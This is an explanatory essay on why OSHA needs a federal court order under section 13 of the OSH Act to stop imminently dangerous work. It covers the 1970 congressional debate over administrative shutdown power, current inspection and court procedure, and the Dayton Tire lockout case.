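# Why OSHA Needs a Court Order to Stop an Imminent Workplace Danger

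## What OSHA can and cannot do about a deadly hazard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, sets and enforces safety rules for most private workplaces in the country. Its inspectors can enter a site, examine the machinery, question workers and start a case against the employer, but they cannot close the site. If an inspector finds a hazard likely to kill someone that day and the employer will not stop work, the government has to ask a federal judge for an order under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act). Anyone who wants a government to be able to halt the training or release of a dangerous AI model likewise has to decide whether an official can issue the order or only a judge can.

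### How ordinary enforcement runs

Congress gave the Secretary of Labor the power to make and enforce workplace safety and health rules. In practice, OSHA and the department's lawyers exercise that power on the Secretary's behalf. Disputes go to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of OSHA and the Labor Department. The President appoints the Commission's three members and the Senate confirms them. Its administrative law judges hear cases first.

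The Act covers almost every private employer. *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that a business with even one employee is covered if it affects interstate commerce, a condition courts have read broadly. The Act's definition of an employer excludes state and local governments. Federal agencies run their own safety programs, which must be consistent with OSHA's standards. OSHA generally stays out where another federal agency already regulates a trade's working conditions. A state may also take over from OSHA under a plan that the Secretary approves, using its own inspectors to enforce its own law.

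Congress narrows OSHA's coverage slightly further through the agency's yearly funding. OSHA may not spend money on enforcement against most farms with ten or fewer workers. Equally small firms in low-hazard industries are exempt from routine inspection, but the funding language, reproduced in OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, still lets the agency take any action the Act allows against an imminent danger at these firms. OSHA's staff is small, with 1,639 full-time positions in fiscal year 2026, of which 1,176 were in federal enforcement.

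The Act requires employers to comply with OSHA's specific standards and to keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, even if no standard covers them. Inspectors check for breaches of either duty. Some inspections begin with a signed complaint from workers, who have a right to request an inspection if they believe that a violation threatens physical harm or that an imminent danger exists.

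When OSHA believes that an employer has broken the law, it issues a written citation that describes the violation, names the rule and sets a "reasonable time" for abatement, the Act's word for correcting the hazard. The employer must post a copy near where the violation occurred. OSHA must act with reasonable promptness and has at most six months after the violation to issue the citation. It usually proposes a penalty as well. OSHA (2025) set the maximum at $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one, and those limits still applied in 2026.

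The employer then has fifteen working days to contest the citation, the penalty or the abatement date. If nobody objects, the citation becomes a final order that no court or agency can review. If the employer objects, OSHA must send the case to the Commission, where an administrative law judge hears it. The judge's decision becomes final after thirty days unless one of the three commissioners calls the case up for review. After the Commission, a federal appeals court may still hear the case.

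Under section 10(b) of the OSH Act, when an employer contests a citation in good faith, and not merely for delay or to avoid penalties, the period for correcting the violation does not begin until the Commission enters its final order. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* instructs inspectors to calculate the new deadline by adding the time originally allowed to the date of that order. For example, if a citation gives an employer ten days to fix a machine and the contest ends fourteen months later, the ten days start then. Contesting only the penalty does not postpone the deadline, and the employer must still correct any uncontested item on time.

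The OSHA rule lets an employer delay a repair until its case is over so that it does not have to pay for one that the Commission later finds the law never required. Congress chose differently for mines, where an operator has to correct a hazard even while it litigates, according to Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement*. The casebook also notes that because the hazard may stay in place during an OSHA case, the agency has an incentive to settle quickly, often by accepting a lower fine in return for an early repair.

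Contests are fairly uncommon, and most end without a hearing. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026) records 30,283 OSHA inspections in fiscal year 2025 and 1,615 new contested cases, roughly one for every nineteen inspections. The commission's judges disposed of 1,753 cases that year, only 23 of them after a hearing. They are not especially slow by the standards of litigation, having closed 96 percent of ordinary cases within seventeen months and 91 percent of complex ones within twenty. Still, those are long periods if the dispute is over a hazard that people work beside every day.

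The Commission, the upper level of review, has been much less able to decide cases. It needs two members to do so. It had one until April 2025, then none, and then one again from November, when OSHRC (2025) announced the swearing-in of Jonathan Snare. By August 2026 it had not announced a second. A lone commissioner can call a case up for review but cannot decide it, so the case can remain undecided until another member joins. Only 33 cases were waiting at the end of fiscal year 2025, but their average age was 26 months. The judge's decision in such a case is not yet a final order, so if the employer is contesting the violation itself in good faith, the time for correcting it has not started to run.

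That may be tolerable for many hazards, but not for one that is about to kill somebody. Congress wrote section 13 for that case. The court application is independent of the citation, so an employer cannot block it by contesting the citation, as OSHA explained in an older edition of its manual. Under the current edition, inspectors may post an imminent danger notice even after the employer has filed its contest.

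### What counts as an imminent danger

Section 13(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act defines imminent dangers as workplace conditions or practices that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious ...". The definition also covers less immediate dangers if the harm can be expected "before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" through the Act's ordinary enforcement procedures.

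Both parts of the test require grave harm. *Imminent Danger*, OSHA's advice page for workers, describes serious physical harm as damage so severe that a part of the body cannot be used, or cannot be used very well. Illness counts too, but only the exposure has to be close at hand. If workers are breathing something today that will shorten their lives, the danger can be imminent even though none of them will feel ill for years.

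Both parts of the definition also require only a reasonable expectation of harm, rather than certainty, and the Act doesn't define this as a percentage. Under OSHA's manual, a serious accident must be "reasonably likely" to occur in the relevant time, so much depends on the judgment of the person assessing the hazard.

For example, a contractor digs a trench twelve feet deep, with straight, unsupported sides, and sends two workers down to lay pipe. Nobody can say that the wall will fall today, but soil can give way without warning and suffocate a person under it in minutes. The danger falls under the first limb because a sensible observer would want both workers out at once.

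Now suppose the contractor has shored the walls properly but left the only ladder sixty feet from where the crew is working. That also breaks OSHA's rules, and someone could die because they might not get out fast enough. OSHA could well cite it as a serious violation, since "serious" refers to how bad the injury would probably be if there were an accident. "Imminent" refers to how soon to expect an accident, and here something else would have to go wrong first, so a citation with a short deadline is a sensible response.

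Suppose, finally, that the trench walls have no support but the crew is not due to go down until Thursday, so no one will die there today. The employer has three weeks to decide whether to contest a citation, and if it does, the deadline for correcting the hazard will not start to run for months. By then the crew will have laid the pipe and filled the trench, or the wall will have collapsed. The second limb covers dangers like this one, which the ordinary procedure cannot remove in time.

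It is less clear how far ahead the second limb reaches. Its limit is the length of the ordinary procedure, which can exceed a year in a contested case. Read literally, it would treat a corroded tank that engineers expect to burst next spring as an imminent danger. OSHA's manual partly supports this reading. It has a separate heading for harm that will occur before the law requires abatement, and it counts the time up to the Commission's final order, though it calls for "clear evidence" and leaves the response to the inspector's superiors. The advice page for workers suggests a much shorter period, describing a threat that could materialize before OSHA had time to investigate. The second limb also contains the word "imminence", so a judge might well hesitate to apply it to a danger a year away.

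### Who can order work to stop

Under section 13(c), an inspector who concludes that an imminent danger exists must tell the workers and the employer about it and say that he or she is recommending court action to the Secretary. The section does not let the inspector give anyone orders. According to OSHA's manual, "The Agency has no authority to order the closing of a worksite." OSHA also cannot order workers to leave the dangerous area.

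The inspector therefore first asks the employer to take the workers out, remove the hazard, and give a satisfactory assurance that nobody will go back until the place is safe. At the trench, the crew might climb out and the contractor might send for shoring. If the employer does all this without unreasonable delay, OSHA does not go to court, although it still issues a citation for the violation. If the employer refuses, the inspector can get permission from the head of the local office to post a Notice of an Alleged Imminent Danger, and tells the workers about their legal protections, which include a limited right to refuse the work. The notice is an official-looking warning that may well frighten an employer into stopping, but it does not oblige anyone to stop.

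OSHA cannot issue an administrative shutdown order, which is a binding order to stop work that an agency official issues without first going to court. If Congress had given inspectors that power, the inspector at the trench could issue one on the spot, and the contractor would have to obey it first and contest it later. A court might review the order afterwards, or not at all if the contractor chose to fix the problem instead.

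Under section 13, OSHA must first go to a judge, who can grant two kinds of temporary relief. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that holds matters in place until the court can hear both sides. A judge can issue one *ex parte*, meaning at one side's request without hearing the other, which may be the only way to get an order in time. Because the employer has had no chance to answer, Congress limited orders issued without notice to five days. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the employer and a chance to be heard, and despite its name, it can last until the underlying case is over. In an OSHA matter that case is the enforcement proceeding, usually a contested citation, so the injunction can keep workers out of danger for the many months in which the citation alone would require no correction.

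Either kind of order can shut a site, require the employer to take specific steps, and bar everyone from the dangerous area except the people needed to make it safe or to shut down a continuous process in an orderly way. At the trench, the order could keep the pipe crew out while another crew puts in the shoring.

The consequences for an employer also depend on whether a court has issued an order. A contractor who violates a court order by sending the crew back down can be punished for contempt. If OSHA has only issued a notice, sending the crew back doesn't violate an order, but the agency may charge the contractor with a willful violation, which carries a much higher penalty. If the wall falls and a worker dies, a willful violation of an OSHA standard can also be a crime.

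## Why Congress required a court order in 1970

In November 1970 both houses of Congress were considering safety bills that would have let the Labor Department stop dangerous work without a court order. The Senate voted to keep that power by a margin of two votes, but the OSH Act that President Nixon signed six weeks later did not include it.

Most of the arguments are in the Congressional Record (1970), the official transcript of proceedings in Congress. Hardly anyone in either chamber opposed having a federal safety law. Speakers on both sides quoted an estimate that accidents at work killed about 14,500 Americans a year, and many states had weak laws or did little to enforce them. The main dispute was over who should write the new federal rules. Labor's allies wanted the Secretary of Labor to do it, while the Nixon administration preferred an independent board of experts appointed by the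 President. The power to shut down a workplace was a narrower question, but it greatly alarmed employers.

### Two versions of the power

Representative Dominick Daniels, a New Jersey Democrat, sponsored the House bill. It let the Secretary, acting through an inspector, close all or part of a plant for up to five days if the inspector found an imminent danger. If the Secretary issued such an order "arbitrarily or capriciously" (roughly, without a reasonable basis), anyone it harmed, including the employer, could sue the United States for damages. Workers could also sue if they were injured because the Secretary arbitrarily or capriciously failed to issue an order.

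Senator Harrison Williams, another New Jersey Democrat, managed the Senate bill, which gave the department a narrower power. The department normally had to go to a federal court. It could issue its own order only if the danger was too close to leave time for that, and the order lapsed after 72 hours, by which time the department had to be in court. The Senate committee also required a regional official of the department to agree with the inspector, in answer to the complaint that one man should not be able to close a factory. Another clause let staff stay to shut down a continuous process safely.

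An inspector at the unsupported trench described earlier could therefore have phoned the regional office, got an official to agree, and ordered the crew out immediately. The department's lawyers would then have had three days to ask a court to take over.

### A two-vote margin in the Senate

On November 17 Senator William Saxbe, an Ohio Republican, moved to delete the provision for a 72-hour order, so that the department would need a court order in every case. Two other Republicans, Peter Dominick of Colorado and Richard Schweiker of Pennsylvania, joined him. Schweiker had already offered the same amendment in committee and lost. The full Senate spent half an hour on it.

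The amendment failed, 40 votes to 42. Eighteen senators did not vote, but colleagues announced that five of them would have voted for the amendment and two against it. Including them, 45 senators were for requiring a court order and 44 were for letting the department issue the order itself, with eleven unaccounted for. The result is therefore poor evidence of whether most senators wanted the department to have this power.

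Williams then accepted two changes that made the power harder to use. Jack Miller, an Iowa Republican, proposed that the department first give the employer a signed, written notice explaining the danger and why it required immediate action. The bill already required the Secretary to set up a procedure for reconsidering orders quickly, and Miller thought an employer could make little use of that procedure without knowing the reasons for the order.

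The other change came from Jacob Javits, a New York Republican who had voted with Williams but called the issue one of the most closely divided in committee. Under his amendment, an order closing all or a substantial part of a business needed the consent of a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee in the Labor Department, which in practice meant the Secretary or one of a few senior deputies. The regional official could still issue an order against a single machine without that consent. The Senate passed the bill 83 to 3, and Saxbe, Schweiker and Dominick all voted for it.

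### How the House gave the power up

The House took up its own bill six days later. Before any vote, Carl Perkins, the Kentucky Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for the bill, announced that Daniels would offer amendments, including one to remove the shutdown power. Daniels had taken the new text, printed in that day's Congressional Record, from a rival bill by William Steiger, a Wisconsin Republican, and Robert Sikes, a Florida Democrat. Much of that text is now section 13 of the OSH Act, including the definition of an imminent danger and the five-day limit on orders without notice.

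In his written explanation, Daniels said that there was no documentation for the fear that inspectors would abuse the power to order shutdowns. He did not say that administrative shutdowns had worked badly anywhere. But he recognized that the fear was widespread, and he wanted a bill to pass. William Randall, a Missouri Democrat, told the House that the most frequent objection in his mail on the bill was to closure without a hearing or a court order. William Scherle, an Iowa Republican who had worked on the bill in subcommittee, asked why the amendments had appeared only after months of work. He answered that Daniels knew the rival bill was going to pass and had panicked.

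Daniels also agreed to narrow the employer's general duty to keep a safe workplace and to drop a clause that critics called "strike with pay". Ten years later, the Supreme Court had to consider what dropping that clause meant. On the second day of debate, Daniels added an independent commission to hear employers' appeals (Congressional Record, 1970). Perkins argued that by then the only real difference between the two bills was who would set the standards.

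The House adopted the Steiger-Sikes substitute anyway, by 220 votes to 173. The department would have needed a court order whichever side won, so the vote was not a judgment on the shutdown power. The Senate had voted directly on that power, and the department's side had narrowly won.

A conference committee of members from both chambers then had to agree on a single text. The Senate bill included the power to stop work without a court order, and the House bill did not. The conferees deleted the Senate's provision. But they sided with the Senate in the larger dispute over who would write the rules, dropping the House's independent board and giving the job to the Secretary of Labor. This mattered a lot to organized labor. Ralph Yarborough, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate's labor committee, had warned that such a board would almost inevitably become a captive of the industries it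 regulated.

Labor also won a stronger general duty in the conference than Daniels had been ready to accept. He had offered to limit penalties to employers who breached the duty and then failed to correct the hazard in time. Under the final Act, OSHA can seek a penalty for the breach itself. The wording of the duty combines the two House texts. Daniels's amendment supplied the phrase "recognized hazards", which he explained as hazards known in the industry, even if a particular employer had never bothered to find out about them. The Steiger-Sikes bill had covered only "readily apparent" hazards, but it supplied the condition that the hazard be causing, or likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.

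Daniels's replacement text included two protections against official error that Congress did not enact. It would have let workers claim damages if the Secretary unreasonably failed to go to court and they were harmed as a result. It would also have let an employer recover a limited sum, set by the judge, for a wrongful restraint. Congress did, however, allow workers to ask a court to order the Secretary to act.

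### The arguments for a judge

Saxbe's main point was that closing a business is a judicial function. An official who has just accused an employer of endangering lives is badly placed to decide whether the accusation is right, while a judge has no stake in it. Schweiker added that the department could make mistakes, that a closure puts employees out of work as well as hurting the owner, and that the government should therefore have to prove its case before closing a business.

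This argument is strongest when the manager and the inspector honestly disagree. Saxbe imagined a manager who insists that a pipe will not explode and that the inspector does not understand the process. That could easily happen under a law covering almost every trade, since no inspector can know them all. The judge would probably know even less about the pipe but could hear engineers from both sides, which should lead to a better decision if there is time for a hearing.

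In the most urgent cases there is no time for a hearing before the closure, so the department asks for an *ex parte* order. The employer would not have had a prior hearing under the Senate bill either. The court order can last longer, since section 13 allows five days without notice and the Senate's administrative order would have run for three, but a judge has at least looked at the government's evidence first. John Erlenborn, an Illinois Republican, said the employer would also know exactly where to challenge the order and could do so the same day or the next. Under Daniels's original bill, Erlenborn said, the employer would have had to find a court and establish that it had jurisdiction. The Senate bill offered quick reconsideration, but by the same department that had issued the order.

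Sikes was more concerned with the cost of a mistake. He told the House that a sudden 72-hour shutdown could substantially ruin many businesses. (The 72-hour limit was the Senate's; the House bill he was attacking allowed five days.) He gave no examples, but a firm with perishable stock or a single large contract would suffer badly. The damages clause in Daniels's original bill would have helped only some of these employers. If a careful and reasonable inspector turned out to be wrong, the order would not have been arbitrary, and the employer would have borne the loss. But the shutdown power in the Senate bill was confined to emergencies, and Williams stressed that it was aimed at the dangerous operation and did not require a plant to put out its furnaces. Nobody tried to compare the expected losses from mistaken closures with the expected deaths from waiting for a judge.

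Some members also worried about the government's neutrality between unions and employers. Sikes warned that if the Secretary abused these powers, the government's relations with both could break down. William Hull, a Missouri Democrat, called provisions of the committee bill "highly disruptive of labor-management relations". The concern makes sense for shutdown orders, because closing a workplace during a pay dispute could give one side leverage, or appear to. Steiger made a similar point about rule-writing, saying that unions had more influence with the Secretary of Labor than with other officials. Requiring a court order removes some of the suspicion because the Secretary no longer makes the final decision, though the department still chooses which employers to take to court.

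Saxbe also thought the power would hardly ever matter. He said that 99 percent of employers would deal with an imminent danger at once. Some of the remaining 1 percent, he said, would refuse outright, so the department would need a court anyway, and the rest would sincerely doubt that the danger existed, so a neutral judge ought to decide. He gave no source for the figure and seems to have meant "nearly all". Even if it was accurate, it doesn't clearly support requiring a court order. If almost all employers complied, the department would rarely have to force a business to close, so employers had little to fear from an administrative power. The workers who needed it would be those employed by the other 1 percent, and they would be in danger while the department prepared its case. Compliance may also depend on the power itself, because employers have more reason to cooperate with an inspector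 who can close the site than with one who can only recommend a lawsuit.

Saxbe's most surprising argument was that workers would be safer if inspectors did not have the power to close a plant. An inspector who alone had to answer for the closing would lose his nerve, he said, but would be willing to go to court and let a judge decide. Javits, who opposed him, partly agreed. He doubted that any regional official would close a plant with thousands of workers without first checking with the Secretary in Washington.

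Officials probably do hesitate before such a big decision. But an inspector who needs a court order must first persuade his superiors and the department's lawyers, who may also hesitate, especially if they think they could lose in court. The Senate bill also no longer let an inspector decide alone. Saxbe's argument applies better to Daniels's original bill, which critics said left the matter to one inspector's judgment.

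Saxbe did not want a judge involved in every case. He said that nobody would object to an inspector shutting down one dangerous machine, and that such a case would never reach a court. But his amendment removed the department's emergency order altogether, for single machines as well as whole plants. Javits's amendment fit Saxbe's distinction better, because it kept the quick procedure for a single machine and required a much more senior official to decide whether to shut down a plant.

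### The arguments for the department

Williams relied mainly on experience in the states. He said at least 29 of them already let safety officials forbid the use of dangerous machinery or work areas under "red tag" or "stop work" laws. He read out New York's, which dated from 1909. It let the state's commissioner put a notice on a dangerous machine or in a dangerous area, and the notice itself prohibited use until the condition was corrected. The passage he read set no time limit and did not require the danger to be imminent, so it was much broader than the power in his own bill.

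His committee had held lengthy hearings with witnesses from every part of industry, and Williams said that it had not heard of a single case in which an official abused one of these laws. This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because employers were campaigning hard against the federal version, and a story about an inspector closing a New York factory for no good reason would have been very useful to them.

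Schweiker and Saxbe replied, reasonably, that the states hardly ever used the power. Schweiker pointed out that Congress was writing a federal law because state enforcement had failed, so it made little sense to use the state laws as a model. Officials who rarely issue orders will rarely issue bad ones, so the states' clean record is weak evidence of what a more active federal agency would do.

However, rare use does not prove that the laws were useless. Inspectors may have been timid, as Saxbe believed, or employers may have fixed a hazard as soon as an inspector was about to tag it. Neither side produced the figures needed to tell which, such as how many orders the states issued and how often employers fixed the hazard without one. The count of 29 shows that the power was common and that industry had long lived with it, but not how well it protected workers.

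Even the number of states is uncertain. Williams said at least 29, which is the safer figure, and less than a week later Daniels put it at 36 plus the District of Columbia in his written explanation. The two may have counted different kinds of law. Someone may also have mixed up two lists, because Perkins used the figure of 36 in the same day's debate for a different group, states with a general duty law.

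Williams also had federal precedents. Congress had passed a coal mine safety law in 1969 that allowed administrative action against imminent dangers. A few months before the debate, it had passed a railroad safety law that let the Secretary of Transportation immediately forbid the use of unsafe equipment or facilities in an emergency that threatened death or injury. In the House, John Dent, a Pennsylvania Democrat, recalled hearing that the coal law would close every mine in the country, which it had not done.

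These laws show that Congress had no general objection to officials stopping work without a judge. Steiger answered that each law covered one limited field, whereas the new law would reach every conceivable kind of business. He was defending his independent standards board, but the point applies to shutdowns too. A mine inspector sees mines every day and knows what a dangerous roof looks like, while an inspector under the new law might visit a foundry one day and a chemical plant the next. That is a reason to worry about mistakes in unfamiliar plants, but a much weaker reason to require a court order to stop work in an unsupported trench, where the danger is easy to recognize and the same in any state.

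### Whether a defied inspector would need a court anyway

William Hathaway, a Maine Democrat, thought much of the House debate was beside the point because an inspector who ordered part of a factory to close could not force the owner to obey. If the owner refused, the inspector would have to go to court. Perkins agreed. Saxbe had made the same argument in the Senate, saying of the inspector that "this man is not a policeman."

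Saxbe concluded from this that if the dispute was going to end up in court, it might as well start there. Hathaway instead reasoned that most manufacturers would obey the inspector, so leaving the power in the bill would spare the courts a lot of unnecessary cases. He added that any employer who wanted a judge could get one by refusing to obey, and said he would vote against Daniels's amendment to remove the power.

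Steiger said that an employer who refused to comply could be penalized under the House committee's bill. Hathaway did not think so, and the two men did not settle the question. If Hathaway was right, Daniels gave up little more than a strongly worded request, and employers had feared something quite mild.

The Senate's text is clearer. On November 17, senators adopted an enforcement amendment by Javits that also created the review commission. It directed the Secretary to propose a penalty against any employer who failed to comply with an administrative shutdown order. The employer would have had fifteen working days to contest the penalty, and the commission would then have held a hearing, so he might have paid nothing until long after the 72 hours were over. The amendment also protected workers from being fired for leaving a workplace on the Secretary's order.

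The Senate's version would have given the order legal force before a judge was involved. A contractor who disobeyed it and kept his crew in the trench would have broken the law, whether or not he was right about the soil, and he could not have punished workers who climbed out because of the order. Hathaway and Saxbe were right that only a court could have physically stopped a determined employer. But many employers who would ignore advice would obey an order if disobeying it carried a penalty, so the government would not have needed a court to stop them.

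### How fast the courts would be

Everyone who favored the court route said it would be quick. Schweiker told the Senate that the department could reach a federal judge within minutes, at any time of day or night, and as fast as it could reach the Secretary of Labor. Steiger told the House that judges were available around the clock. Erlenborn expected the whole process to take "no more than a matter of a few hours" in most cases. Daniels, the most optimistic, wrote that the Secretary should be able to get an order "within a matter of minutes rather than hours" if he used his authority efficiently.

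If they were right, the Senate's 72-hour order was almost redundant, since the department could use it only when there was no time to go to court. Javits's amendment had also made the order slower to issue for large closures, such as a whole factory, because the inspector would have needed approval from a senior official in Washington. Finding that official at night might have taken as long as finding a judge.

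An official can agree to an order over the telephone after hearing what the inspector saw, but a judge can grant one only after somebody files a petition and presents evidence that the danger meets the legal test. An inspector usually cannot do that alone at the worksite. Saxbe said the courts had handled dangerous situations this way for decades and asked whether anyone thought the method slow. Daniels said the courts had shown they could respond quickly in emergencies. Neither gave an example of how long a court had taken.

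## How OSHA gets a court order, step by step

The sponsors of the 1970 law expected judges to act within hours, or even minutes. But a judge cannot act until the Labor Department asks. Under OSHA's current procedure, an inspector first has to reach the site, decide that the danger is imminent, and give the employer a chance to remove it. Two managers and a government lawyer then have to consider whether to go to court. The edition of OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* that took effect in April 2020 sets a firm deadline for the inspection but none for the steps after it.

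### Getting an inspector to the site

OSHA runs a telephone line for reporting imminent dangers, and its inspectors sometimes find one while on a site for another reason. The area director, who heads the local office, assesses each report and assigns an inspector. Under the manual, OSHA should make every effort to inspect the day the report arrives and must inspect by the following day. An inspector who is already on site must look into the danger immediately and can continue the rest of the inspection only after it is resolved.

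An inspection the next day can come too late for workers in a trench. If someone calls at eight on Monday morning, an inspection on Tuesday afternoon meets the deadline, but by then the crew may have laid the pipe and left. So if the office can't send anyone at once, the area director or a deputy phones the employer, asks about the conditions and tries to persuade the employer to get the workers out. OSHA usually inspects without warning, but its regulations allow advance notice of an imminent danger inspection if that will get the hazard removed sooner. A dishonest contractor might use the warning to hide evidence, but if he also gets the crew out of the trench, the call has served its main purpose.

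The employer may also refuse to let the inspector in. OSHA must then get a search warrant, according to a guide to these inspections by Ogletree, a law firm that advises employers. That rule comes from a 1978 Supreme Court case, *Marshall v. Barlow's*, which shows how long a refusal can delay an inspection. As Open Casebook recounts, the owner of an Idaho business turned an inspector away, and the Secretary of Labor took three months to ask a court for help. The court ordered the owner to admit the inspector on December 30, 1975. The owner saw the order a week later and refused again. Nobody had complained about a hazard there, so OSHA had little reason to hurry, and it would presumably move much faster in an emergency. Even then, it would need a judge's permission to enter before it could gather the evidence for an order stopping the work.

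### The inspector's judgment and the request to fix the hazard

Once inside, the inspector compares the conditions with the definition in section 13(a). According to Ogletree, inspectors interview workers and supervisors, take photographs and instrument readings, collect samples, and review the company's safety records. They may also consult a specialist if the case is complicated. At the unsupported trench, a tape measure and a few photographs might be nearly enough. Inspectors need air readings if they suspect a poisonous gas, and they may need an engineer if there is a dispute about whether a pressure vessel will hold.

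Section 13(c) requires the inspector to warn both the workers and the employer as soon as he or she concludes that the danger is imminent. Under OSHA's manual, the inspector instead informs the employer as soon as reasonably practicable and asks the employer to notify the workers and remove them. The inspector speaks to the workers later, either to explain that the danger has gone or to tell them that OSHA has posted a notice. In most cases this probably makes a difference of minutes. But the statute makes the inspector responsible for warning the workers, and a contractor who has just sent a crew into a dangerous trench may not pass the warning on.

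The employer can end the matter here by removing the danger and assuring OSHA that it will not return. Under the manual, the employer can give that assurance by starting a permanent repair immediately, or by showing a good-faith effort to make one as soon as possible while keeping everyone out of the area. If protective equipment would remove the danger, the employer can instead issue it and strictly enforce its use, and workers can then return before the permanent repair. A roofing crew, for example, might return to the roof in harnesses.

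The inspector has to check these promises by looking at the site, but the manual's rules on imminent danger set no date for a second visit. A contractor could bring the crew up while the inspector watches and send them down again an hour later, and OSHA might not find out unless a worker called.

### What the posted notice does

An employer may refuse to remove the danger, or may be unable to because, for example, the nearest shoring is a day's drive away. In either case, if the danger is immediate, the inspector must contact the area director at once for permission to post a Notice of an Alleged Imminent Danger.

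The notice records only OSHA's opinion, which no judge has reviewed, and does not order work to stop. The contractor can leave it posted and keep digging without violating any order. A state red tag, by contrast, is itself an order not to use the machine.

The notice still helps OSHA if it later charges a willful violation, because an employer who has read it can hardly claim to have been unaware of the hazard. The inspector also has to warn the employer that a federal court can restrain the work, and to tell the workers about their right to refuse it. Some crews will leave when they hear that, depending partly on how much they trust the law to protect them.

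If OSHA's managers decide not to go to court, they instruct the inspector to remove the notice, even if the employer has changed nothing. Workers therefore can't safely assume that the hazard is gone when the notice comes down.

### From the inspector to the courthouse

The inspector cannot file a court case. After giving permission for the notice, the area director contacts the regional administrator, who oversees OSHA's offices in the region. The two decide whether to consult the regional solicitor, who heads the Labor Department's legal office there, about a temporary restraining order. The managers and lawyers then assess the case together and, "if warranted", arrange for court action.

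The manual calls this court action "expedited" but sets no time limit in hours for any part of it. It also doesn't require managers to go to court when the inspector recommends it. They may think the evidence is thin, or hope that another phone call will persuade the employer. Both are reasonable considerations, but the crew may be in the trench while the managers weigh them.

Only the Secretary of Labor can bring the suit, but the Secretary doesn't have the final say over it. Under the US Code's *Injunction proceedings* and the section that follows it, the Solicitor of Labor may represent the Secretary in court, but the Attorney General directs and controls the litigation. This may matter very little in an urgent case, since the Labor Department's own lawyers can appear.

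OSHA's manual covers cases where harm may occur before the department can get even a temporary restraining order. The inspector then confers with the area director "to determine a course of action". The manual doesn't specify the action, and there are few options. OSHA can keep pressing the employer, post the notice and make sure that the workers understand the danger. If none of that works, it has no legal power to stop the job in time.

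If the case goes ahead, the department's lawyers file a petition in a federal district court. Section 13 applies the ordinary federal rule on emergency orders, Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. To get an order without first notifying the employer, the lawyers need a sworn statement of specific facts, drawn from the inspector's measurements and photographs. It must clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will happen before the employer can be heard. A lawyer must also certify in writing what the department did to give notice and why the court should not require it.

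A judge can act quickly once the Labor Department files a case. In April 2015 the department sued Lear Corporation, which made car seats in Selma, Alabama, accusing it of interfering with an investigation into dangerous conditions. A judge issued a temporary restraining order the next day, according to the Selma Workers Organizing Committee's *Feds Charge Alabama Hyundai Supplier with Obstructing Health and Safety Investigation* (2015). The case concerned retaliation against workers who spoke out, not section 13, and the account comes from a campaign on the workers' side. Still, it suggests Congress was roughly right that judges would act quickly, though this order took until the next day rather than minutes.

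In *Perez v. Lear Corporation* (2015), in the US District Court for the Southern District of Alabama, the company opposed the government's motion and asked the judge to strike parts of the government's sworn statements. An employer in a section 13 case can do the same, so even a statement that the government's lawyers prepare in an afternoon has to withstand a challenge from well-paid opposing lawyers.

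### What the government has to prove

The Secretary must prove that conditions in the workplace meet the definition of an imminent danger by showing both how serious the harm would be and how soon to expect it. Section 13 does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

In the trench case, the department might offer the inspector's account of the trench's depth and lack of support, an expert's view of the soil, and a worker's statement that the crew is due back at one o'clock. The statutory definition doesn't require the employer to have refused to keep the crew out, but the lawyers would certainly want to prove that he did, because a contractor who has already promised to stop can argue that there is nothing left for the judge to stop.

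Under Section 13(a), the judge decides only how dangerous the workplace is and how soon someone is likely to be hurt. The Secretary does not have to prove that the employer broke an OSHA rule. OSHA normally issues a citation as well, but the Commission decides whether it is valid. The government can therefore be right about the violation and still fail to get its order, as happened at a tire factory in Oklahoma City.

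### Dayton Tire, 1993–94

On October 19, 1993, a worker at the Dayton Tire plant was preparing an assembly machine to make a different size of tire. He accidentally tripped a switch, and the machine started and caught him in its moving parts. He later died of his injuries. OSHA began an inspection the same day, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Dayton Tire, Bridgestone/Firestone*.

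The inspection concerned OSHA's "lockout/tagout" standard, which generally requires employers to have workers lock off a machine's power before servicing it, so that it can't start unexpectedly. Workers at the plant changed parts and cleared jams on several kinds of machine without doing this. OSHA issued its citation on April 18, 1994, one day before the six-month limit would have expired if counted from the accident. During those six months, Dayton did not give the workers locks or write the required procedures.

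The department also sued under section 13. Robert Reich, then Secretary of Labor, later described delivering the court papers to the plant himself. He remembered doing this on a Monday and announcing the fine at the same meeting. April 18 was a Monday, so the department probably filed its suit on or very close to that day. Reich wanted the court to make the company supply a device, which he priced at $6, for cutting off the power while workers cleaned or unjammed the machines. The order would not have closed the factory. The head of OSHA had warned him that asking a court for such an order would be "dicey".

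In *Reich v. Dayton Tire*, Judge Leonard (1994) found no imminent danger. He ruled on May 19, a month after the citation and seven months after the accident. Many years later, the department's lawyers defended the citation in an appeals court. In *Final Brief for the Secretary of Labor*, Smith, Woodward and colleagues (2011) acknowledged the judge's finding but pointed out that he had not ruled on whether Dayton had violated the lockout standard.

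The Commission decided that it had. It found many instances of workers accidentally starting the machines they were servicing, and evidence that one person could restart a machine within seconds. It also held that the department did not have to quantify the risk to show that the standard applied. An appeals court later upheld dozens of the violations, AP reported, but set aside the finding that they were willful.

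These rulings don't contradict each other, because a factory can break a safety rule for years and put its workers at real risk on every shift without the next serious accident being close enough to satisfy section 13. That test is hard to apply to this kind of danger. The chance of an accident may be small each time a worker reaches into a machine, but with 1,200 employees and hundreds of machines, somebody is likely to get hurt eventually, and nobody can predict when.

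The department's six-month wait can't have helped its case, because an employer can reasonably ask why a danger OSHA has known about since October became an emergency in April. The manual allows OSHA to identify an imminent danger late, after further study of the file, and to post its notice when it delivers the citation. That is useful when new evidence turns up, but the fatal accident at Dayton happened on the first day of the inspection.

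The ordinary procedure, however, did not produce a final order from the Commission until September 2010, more than sixteen years after the citation. Nobody would have predicted such a long delay in 1994, but with hindsight, the government could have argued much more strongly that a serious injury was likely before that procedure removed the hazard.

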